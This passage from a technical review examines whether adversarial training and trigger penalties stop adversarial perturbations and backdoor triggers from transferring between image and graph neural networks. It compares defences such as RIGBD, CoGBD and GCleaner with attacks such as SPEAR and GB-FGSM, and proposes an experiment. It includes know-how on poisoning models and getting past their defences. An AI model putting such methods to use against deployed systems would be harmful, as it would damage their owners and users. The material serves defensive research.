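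The derivation also covers a different kind of perturbation from the one Yu and colleagues tested. It multiplies the average gradient by a single change, so it covers a perturbation that is the same for every picture, whereas they made a separate perturbation for each picture. Their argument therefore fits optimised triggers, which they didn't test, better than it fits their own experiments.

The experiments used five architectures as both surrogates and victims on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8. The table gives accuracies, and its last two columns average over the four attacks run with both kinds of surrogate.

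| Training of the victim | Clean pictures | Attacks from ordinary surrogates | Attacks from surrogates trained like the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 14% | 17% |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 82% | 67% |
| Random pattern, size 16 | 93% | 72% | 65% |
| Learned pattern | 92% | 83% | 62% |

(For ordinary training, both kinds of surrogate are ordinary, so the gap between 14 and 17 per cent gives an idea of the variation between tests.)

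Yu and colleagues optimise a learned pattern together with the network. Over all seven attacks using ordinary surrogates, its accuracy averaged about 83 per cent, compared with about 82 for adversarial training. (They print an average of 83.9, but the seven figures average 82.9.) Against the most effective of these attacks, its accuracy fell to 77 per cent, while that of adversarial training stayed above 80. The learned pattern kept about 9 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training and took about a quarter as long to train.

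Much of this advantage disappears when the attacker copies the defence. The learned pattern lost 21 points, more than any other method, perhaps because patterns learned from the same data resemble one another. The random pattern lost 7. Perturbations from ordinary surrogates reduced the adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy by only about 1 point, but perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates reduced it by 16. Testing with ordinary surrogates alone would have made these networks seem almost immune.

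The white-box evidence is much thinner. Anyone who knows $\tau$ can subtract it, which leaves a picture on which the network guesses. An attack budget of 8 is enough to cancel a pattern of size 8 completely. Yu and colleagues confirmed that the reversed pattern works as an attack, and that it soon loses its effect as more of its entries have the wrong sign. The defence in effect gives the network a universal perturbation of its own, and relies on the attacker either not finding that perturbation or lacking the budget to cancel it. Yu and colleagues did not report the obvious next attack, optimising perturbations on the complete system with $\tau$ included.

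### Ensembles with different weaknesses

A defender can also train several networks together, penalise any alignment between their gradients, and let them vote. A perturbation that fools one member should then miss the others. The formula for aligned gradients shows how much this could achieve. If $K$ members have gradients at right angles to one another, and $\varphi_k$ is the angle between an attacker's change and the gradient of member $k$, then

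$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos^2 \varphi_k \leq 1$$

No surrogate can therefore align well with every member of the ensemble. With three members, the highest cosine an attacker can reach with all three at once is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. An attacker who has the members' weights can reach this by moving along the sum of the members' gradients. The ensemble weakens such an attack by less than half, so it mainly defends against attackers who don't have the weights.

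In real image networks, removing the alignment may not be enough to stop transfer. In the earlier measurements, perturbations often transferred between ordinary networks whose gradients were barely aligned. For 30 per cent of pictures, Tramèr and colleagues also found more than 50 perturbations, all at right angles to one another, that each fooled the same ordinary Inception v3. Two members could have perpendicular gradients and still be fooled by some of the same perturbations, particularly if their losses curve sharply. Training would have to limit curvature as well as alignment, and the evaluation should include an attack on all members together.

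### Hardened models as surrogates

The transfer rate of perturbations built on a hardened model depends on how the model was hardened and on which model is attacked. Single-step adversarial training produced poor surrogates. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 mislabelled 38.0 per cent of pictures when the perturbations came from an ordinary Inception v3, but 30.8 per cent when they came from a hardened Inception v3. Gradient masking explains the drop. Perturbations that follow a misleading gradient are weak against any model, so the lower rate doesn't show that the two networks had stopped sharing weaknesses.

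Mild training against stronger perturbations has the opposite effect and produces some of the best surrogates for attacking ordinary networks. For attacks on hardened networks, it matters most that the surrogate and victim were trained the same way. *Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (2018) cites an early finding that iterative attacks transfer more easily between networks trained with the same strategy, and Yu and colleagues' results for adversarial training agree.

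All of this evidence comes from perturbations made for single images. Fixed triggers could behave differently, and their appearance gives only conflicting hints about whether they do. On the hardened segmentation network, Mummadi and colleagues' trigger clearly showed parts of the target scene, which other models might recognise too. Shafahi and colleagues' triggers for hardened classifiers had less visible structure than those for ordinary ones. Neither group gave its classifiers a target label, so the difference may come from the task.

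### Alternative triggers after a planted one is gone

Work on planted triggers raises the same doubt about defences that remove one pattern. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of image networks, applied published repair methods, and then looked for other patterns that still produced the target label.

The researchers averaged the network's internal features over clean pictures and over pictures with the planted trigger. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents the backdoor. They then searched for perturbations that raise the target label's probability and also move the features in that direction. The table shows success rates on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 after two fine-tuning repair methods, BAN and NAD.

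| Planted trigger | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Blended picture | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Warping | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Pattern that depends on the input | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

The repairs cut the success rate of most planted triggers to about the 10 per cent expected by chance, but the alternative triggers still worked. Retraining on the alternatives with correct labels didn't help much either. For the white patch, a new search after this retraining, with a pixel change of 8, succeeded on 97 per cent of pictures.

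Abad and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the backdoor survives inside the network after the trigger stops working, because they did not run the same search on networks that had never had a backdoor. They checked only that the planted patterns had no effect on such networks. Before any repair, an ordinary targeted attack that ignored the backdoor direction also succeeded on 98 per cent of pictures for the white patch, with a pixel change of 8. Clean networks are also vulnerable to this kind of attack, so the alternative triggers may exploit a weakness that existed before the poisoning.

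For optimised triggers, the finding is mainly another reason to test a defence on new patterns as well as the one it removed. Abad and colleagues built each alternative trigger for one picture and one network, so the experiment doesn't show that another fixed trigger would work. They leave universal alternatives and transfer between networks to later work.

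## What the graph experiments show

Nobody seems to have published a study that trains a graph network against GB-FGSM or similar triggers and then measures transfer, or one that applies the same trigger-response penalty to both graphs and images. The closest experiments instead harden graph networks against fake nodes built for one graph, altered links between real nodes, or planted triggers.

### Training against injected nodes

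*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets rules for testing attacks and defences that make nearly every attack a transfer attack. The attacker can see the whole graph except for the test labels, but doesn't know the victim model or its defence. The attacker may add a limited number of fake nodes, each with a limited number of links, and usually designs them using a surrogate model. The defender trains without seeing the test nodes. The 2020 KDD Cup contest had included the test nodes in its training graph, so defenders could memorise the genuine nodes and pick out the fakes.

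The benchmark includes five ways of injecting nodes, seven types of graph network and five defences. Zheng and colleagues report that adversarial training, if properly used, made various types of network much more robust. So did layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale. This is the best evidence that adversarial training can reduce transfer to graph networks, but the attack differs from GB-FGSM in several ways. In an example for the benchmark's version of Cora, the attacker adds up to 20 nodes with up to 20 links each and can set their features to any value in a range. Any wrong label counts as a success, and a fake node only has to work on the nodes it was built to attack.

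Later work suggests that training on weak attacks can protect against stronger ones. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested detectors that look for malicious traffic in a graph of connected machines. The attacker added up to 1,000 machines that sent harmless traffic. Detectors trained on mild perturbations consistently beat ordinary ones, even under the heaviest attacks. But one type of detector was barely affected until the attacker had added more than 100 machines, whereas GB-FGSM needs a single node. Resistance to large amounts of harmless traffic is therefore weak evidence of resistance to one node with optimised features.

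*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* used much stronger attacks, computed from the gradients of the model under attack. Fake nodes that changed only 2 per cent of the links could halve a model's accuracy. Training on such attacks made the models more robust, but the attacks were white-box and did not use a fixed trigger.

Testing whether hardening stops transfer also requires attacks that transfer to ordinary models. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that attacks generally transferred poorly between types of graph network, except for those built on GATs. But *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that a fixed attack worked equally well on other models. The attacker picks a few real nodes, called anchors, and switches the links between them and whichever node the attacker wants to mislabel. The anchors often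 belonged to the same class, which may explain the transfer. In a citation graph, linking a paper to several papers on one subject moves its neighbourhood average towards that subject in any network that averages over neighbours.

*GUARD* (2022) defends against this kind of attack without retraining the model. It computes a list of likely anchors once and cuts their links to any node that needs protection. A new fake paper would not be on the list, so this defence would probably miss GB-FGSM.

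### How a graph network can appear robust

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) showed that earlier tests had exaggerated the benefits of adversarial training. In the usual task on the Cora citation graph, the test papers are already in the graph during training, with only their labels hidden. A model could store the clean graph and use that copy whenever someone altered the links. It would be perfectly robust and lose no accuracy, but it could not handle new papers.

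Real models came close to doing this. Earlier studies had combined adversarial training with self-training, in which an ordinary model predicts the labels of the unlabelled papers and a new model trains on those predictions. On Cora, Gosch and colleagues found that self-training accounted for most of the gain in a GCN's robustness, and that adversarial training without it could even do harm. When they applied both to GPRGNN, a more flexible network, its accuracy hardly changed however many links they altered, because it had learned to ignore the links and had memorised each paper's predicted label.

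The same thing could happen with a trigger-response penalty that uses unlabelled papers. To prevent it, the defender has to remove the test papers from the training graph as well as hide their labels.

Gosch and colleagues repeated their experiments with the test papers removed. The table shows accuracy on Cora against an attacker that used the target model's gradients and could alter a number of links equal to 10 or 25 per cent of those around the test papers.

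| Network and training | No attack | 10% of links | 25% of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 79.9% | 60.8% | 47.9% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 81.8% | 69.4% | 61.7% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 82.4% | 72.6% | 70.0% |

Adversarial training therefore helped even without memorisation, though at 25 per cent changing the network contributed more to the improvement. On Citeseer, adversarial training contributed more. Switching from the GCN to GPRGNN added 5.5 percentage points with ordinary training, and adversarial training added a further 19.3.

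GPRGNN's design suggests how this could carry over to GB-FGSM. The network first scores each paper from its own words, which gives a table of scores $H$, and then mixes the scores of nearby papers using learned weights $T$:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}(T H)$$

If we ignore the dilution of the real neighbours, a fake paper $u$ shifts the margin of a real paper $v$ between the target label $t$ and another label $c$ by

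$$T_{vu} \, (H_{ut} - H_{uc})$$

Training can shrink either factor. With a smaller $T_{vu}$, the model relies less on neighbours, which weakens every fake paper, regardless of its words or which surrogate supplied them. Shrinking the second factor makes the model less responsive to particular words, which may protect it only against triggers that use those words. Training on altered links acts mainly on $T$.

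Adversarial training also reduces the influence of real neighbours. When the training attack could rewire whole neighbourhoods, GPRGNN learned to ignore the graph almost completely. Gosch and colleagues therefore limited the attack to half of each node's links on most graphs. Linking one fake paper to a real paper falls within that limit if the real paper has at least two links, so the hardened GPRGNN might well resist GB-FGSM to some extent. But its training never included new papers whose words an attacker had chosen.

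They also computed a guarantee that holds whichever model an attack was built on, including an unknown surrogate. It applies to a version of each model that takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph. On Citeseer, the share of papers that this version labelled correctly, and would still label correctly after any three links were added, was 2 per cent for the GCN, 44 per cent for the ordinary GPRGNN and 69 per cent for the hardened one. Such a guarantee would settle the question of transfer for a given budget, but this one covers only links between existing papers, so it doesn't rule out an attack that adds a fake paper with new words.

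Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, object to adversarial training for a different reason. If an attack changes enough of a node's neighbourhood, the correct label may change too, and adversarial training then teaches the model the wrong label. This seems a minor problem for GB-FGSM, since one false citation doesn't change what a paper is about. It would matter more for a defender who trained against many fake neighbours at once.

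### Defences that work until the attacker knows about them

Many graph defences use a rule about what normal links look like. One of them cuts links between papers with few words in common, because earlier attacks had mostly added such links. An attacker who knows the rule can link similar papers instead. Li and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Mujkanovic and colleagues, who sorted defences into seven groups and designed an attack for one defence in each. None of those defences was as robust as its developers had first reported.

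Li and colleagues tried to learn what attacks look like instead of relying on fixed rules. They attacked a graph repeatedly, trained several detectors to tell the added links from the original ones, and deleted any link that at least one detector flagged. They then attacked the whole system with full knowledge of the detectors. Links that escaped detection did much less damage, even to an ordinary GCN with no defence, so they concluded that the most harmful links are the easiest to recognise.

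It isn't clear that this trade-off holds for GB-FGSM. Chen and colleagues' word filter made little difference to their attack, but it was a much weaker test of normality than a trained detector. Nobody seems to have tried GB-FGSM against such a detector.

### RIGBD and the attack that gets past it

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2025) presents RIGBD, a defence developed by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who had earlier built the planted-trigger attack DPGBA. RIGBD finds poisoned training nodes by dropping links. In a DPGBA attack, removing the link to the trigger usually changes the poisoned node's prediction much more than removing an ordinary link does. RIGBD then trains a model to stop giving the poisoned nodes the target label.

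RIGBD trains a model on the poisoned graph, drops each link with probability 0.5, and records the predictions. It does this $K = 20$ times. If $p_i$ is the list of label probabilities for node $i$ before any links are dropped and $p_i^k$ is the list after the $k$th round, the node's score is

$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i, \, p_i^k\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two lists are. A trigger's link disappears in about ten of the 20 rounds, so poisoned nodes tend to get high scores. RIGBD takes the label of the highest-scoring node as the target label $t$. It goes down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treats the nodes above that point as suspects. Then it trains a new model to minimise

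$$\sum_{\text{suspects}} \ln p_t \; + \sum_{\text{other nodes}} J$$

The first term penalises predicting the target label when a trigger is present, so it is a trigger-response penalty. The defender doesn't need to know the suspects' true labels.

Across six graphs and three attacks, RIGBD kept the attack success rate below 0.4 per cent, with little or no loss of accuracy in most cases. The penalty's effect is clearer in a test with deliberately poor detection. On OGB-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of rounds to two and the chance of dropping a link to 0.1, so that RIGBD found only 17.4 per cent of the poisoned nodes. Deleting those nodes and training normally left a success rate of about 80 per cent. Applying the penalty to them during training reduced it to 1.9 per cent, although most of the poisoned nodes were still in the training data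 with false labels.

DPGBA makes a different trigger for each node, so the model had not seen the test triggers. Penalising a small sample of triggers therefore protected it against new ones from the same generator. The experiment doesn't show whether the protection extends to triggers from a different generator or surrogate.

RIGBD's penalty also deals with a weakness that clean training data doesn't remove. Zhang and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora without any poisoned nodes and then used DPGBA triggers on it. These succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for a random guess among seven labels. On OGB-arxiv, the rate was 5.4 per cent against 2.5 per cent. These triggers were acting as optimised triggers, because the victim had never seen them. (Random guessing is a rough baseline, since the labels aren't equally common and even a harmless fake neighbour changes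 some predictions.)

A year later, *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested RIGBD against SPEAR, an attack that changes the features of the poisoned node itself and adds no links. SPEAR is allowed to alter 2 per cent of the features, which on Cora is about 29 words. The table gives attack success rates with RIGBD in place, except in the last row, which shows SPEAR against an undefended GCN.

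| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA (clusters of fake nodes) | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| UGBA (clusters made to resemble the attacked node) | 13% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| DPGBA (clusters made to resemble real nodes) | 12% | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| SPEAR (changed features) | 62% | 90% | 100% | 97% |
| SPEAR, no defence | 97% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

RIGBD kept the success rate below 15 per cent for all the attacks that used clusters, but did almost nothing against SPEAR on three of the four graphs. SPEAR has no trigger link for RIGBD to drop, and its poisoned nodes reacted to losing a link just as clean nodes did.

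GB-FGSM resembles both kinds of attack, because it connects a fake paper to the real one with a single link but depends on the fake paper's words to succeed. Dropping that link restores the original label, so a defender who dropped links at test time might notice the attack. But RIGBD searches the training graph for poisoned nodes, and GB-FGSM leaves none there. *LoSplit* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a defence against both clusters and changed features, has the same problem. It looks for nodes that the model learns unusually fast early in training, because false labels tied to a trigger are easy to learn.

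RIGBD failed against SPEAR because it couldn't find the poisoned nodes, so its penalty was never properly tested on them. The result is therefore not evidence that training against one kind of trigger doesn't protect against another. Pan and colleagues' own defence, CoGBD, uses a similar penalty but finds suspect nodes differently. SPEAR's success rate against it was 7 per cent on PubMed and 0 on the other three graphs. A penalty can evidently remove a model's response to changed features if the defender knows where to apply it. To test whether protection carries over, researchers would need to train a model on clusters alone, without any SPEAR nodes in the data, and then use SPEAR's features on that model.

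CoGBD trains a network to reconstruct each node's features and its neighbours' features, and flags the 3 per cent of nodes with the largest errors. The idea is that a trigger makes a node less like its neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, the average similarity between a node and its neighbours was 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for nodes poisoned by SPEAR. On Flickr the averages were 0.32 and 0.31, yet CoGBD stopped the attack there too, so average similarity can't be the whole explanation.

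A fake paper with 100 words picked for one subject would probably stand out in such a similarity check, because it would share few words with a paper on another subject. The attacker could add words from the attacked paper, but would then need a different fake paper for each target. The check might therefore be most useful for forcing attackers to give up fixed triggers, even if it didn't stop every attack.

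### Rebuilding a trigger and unlearning it

Backdoor unlearning is closer to the training loop described earlier, because the defender computes a trigger from the model. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces GCleaner, a method for models that label whole graphs. It starts with a small set of clean graphs and a model that already contains a backdoor. GCleaner uses an explanation method to find the nodes in each graph that matter least to the prediction, and replaces them with a trial cluster. It then adjusts the cluster until the model represents very different graphs almost identically, as it would if a planted trigger controlled its output.

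To remove the backdoor, GCleaner makes two copies of the model. It fine-tunes one on clean data and freezes it as a teacher, then trains the other to imitate the teacher on both clean and triggered graphs. This weakens the link between the rebuilt trigger and the target label. On four datasets, including molecules and Bitcoin transactions, GCleaner cut the success rate of planted triggers to about 10 per cent, using only 1 per cent of the clean data.

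The rebuilt cluster doesn't have to match the planted one, so the result is some evidence that training against one pattern can disable a related one. But the two patterns exploit the same backdoor, whereas an ordinary GCN may have many separate groups of words that favour a subject, and unlearning one group might not affect the others. Abad and colleagues found alternative triggers in repaired image networks, which is a reason to search the repaired graph model again.

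### Why hardening is different on graphs

A defender can check the search for triggers more thoroughly on these graphs than on images, because each word is either present or absent. A defender can test a hardened GCN with the LGCB trigger, which exactly optimises the sum of the margins if the ReLU is left out. If the LGCB trigger does more damage than a GB-FGSM trigger of the same size, the gradient search has failed, possibly because of gradient masking. Li and colleagues also point out that a defender can delete a suspicious link from a graph, whereas a perturbation blends into the image it alters.

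The shortage of labels makes results on graphs less stable. Chen and colleagues trained on 10 per cent of Cora, about 250 papers, or roughly 35 per subject. A word that occurs in only two or three of these papers can get a high score by chance. Two hardened models might then have different weak words because they trained on different papers, which would look like a reduction in transfer. Comparing them with ordinary models trained on the same splits would show whether this had happened.

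The number of links also matters. If $d$ counts the attacked paper's links, including the one to itself and the one to the fake, then the fake paper's weight after two rounds of averaging is

$$a_v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}} \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

The weight is 0.34 for a paper with one real link, 0.19 for one with four, and 0.04 for a typical BlogCatalog user with 66. If the word scores are equal, the same words therefore shift the margin of the paper with one link almost eight times as far as the BlogCatalog user's. Chen and colleagues suggest adding links to vulnerable nodes as a defence. Doubling a paper's links from four to eight would lower the weight to 0.13, leaving most of the effect. A model can seem well protected on average while its least connected papers remain easy to flip, so success rates should be broken down by number of links.

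Finally, adding a neighbour is often easier than changing existing data. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that editing existing nodes or links requires permission and can set off alarms, whereas anyone who can upload a paper or open an account can add a node. The attacker also doesn't always need a surrogate. *PEANUT* (2026) builds fake nodes from the victim's internal descriptions of its nodes, without gradients or a second model, and finds that networks that rely more on neighbours are more vulnerable. Reducing the weight of each neighbour might therefore stop this attack, but making surrogates useless would not.

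### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test could start with Cora, where GB-FGSM triggers transfer well between ordinary GCNs. The experimenter would remove the test papers and their links from the training graph, train a GCN in each of the following ways, and repeat everything on ten random splits.

| Training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Baseline |
| Fake papers with random words | Shows how much comes from seeing fake neighbours of any kind |
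| Seven fixed triggers from one ordinary GCN, one per label | Shows the effect of training on known patterns |
| GB-FGSM triggers rebuilt from the current model, all seven labels | Tests the full trigger-response penalty |
| The same, but for only four of the seven labels | Shows whether protection extends to labels left out of training |

All five would use the same number of labelled papers, and either all or none would use self-training. The two methods with rebuilt triggers need testing at several penalty weights, because a single weight could make either one look too weak or exaggerate its drawbacks.

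The experimenter would then attack each model with triggers of 25, 50 and 100 words for every label, drawn from the four sources described earlier. The surrogates should include ordinary and hardened versions of GCNs, GATs and GraphSAGE models, and none of them should have supplied triggers for training. The experimenter would also build a trigger from word counts alone. If hardening stops the surrogates' triggers but not the word-count trigger, the model still relies on shared features that an attacker can find by counting words.

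Each attacked paper needs three controls: an empty fake paper, a fake paper with random words, and a real paper on the target subject. The empty paper measures dilution, and the random words show what an attacker could achieve without optimisation. The real paper shows whether the model still uses genuine neighbours. A hardened GCN that ignores them resists the attack by giving up the main benefit of a graph network. The hardened GCN's clean accuracy should therefore be compared with that of an ordinary GCN and that of a network that uses only each paper's own words.

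Besides success rates, the experimenter should record how far each trigger shifts the victim's margin beyond the shift from an empty fake paper. Let $M$ be the average shift from a transferred trigger and $W$ the average shift from the best white-box trigger found. Their ratio $O = M/W$ is the share of the white-box effect that transfers. If primes mark the same quantities after hardening, then

$$\ln \frac{M'}{M} = \ln \frac{W'}{W} + \ln \frac{O'}{O}$$

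The first term on the right is the part of the change that comes from lower sensitivity to triggers in general, and the second is the part that comes from the victim no longer resembling the surrogate. In the earlier six-word example, hardening reduced the shift from the old trigger from 0.84 to 0.06 and the best white-box shift from 0.96 to 0.66. On this measure, only 14 per cent of the fall came from lower sensitivity. The other 86 per cent came from lost resemblance, which an attacker may be able to restore with a hardened surrogate. (If $M'$ is zero or negative, the logarithm is undefined, and the experimenter should report $W'/W$ and $O'$ instead.)

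Hardening would count as a general defence if, at every budget, triggers from hardened surrogates did little better than random words, $W$ also fell sharply for the labels left out of training, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of the ordinary GCN. If $W$ fell only for the four labels used in training, the model would have learned to resist particular words. If $W$ barely changed but triggers from ordinary surrogates failed, most of the protection would come from the hardened model being different from those surrogates.

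On Cora, at the speed Chen and colleagues report, building 100-word GB-FGSM triggers for all seven labels on 50 models would take less than three minutes, and rebuilding them during training would add about ten minutes for each penalty weight. PubMed is large enough to divide between attacker and defender, so that the surrogate and victim models share no papers. BlogCatalog would be the harder test of the measurements, because triggers there already lose much of their effect when transferred between ordinary models, and a further drop after hardening would be easier to mistake for a successful defence.
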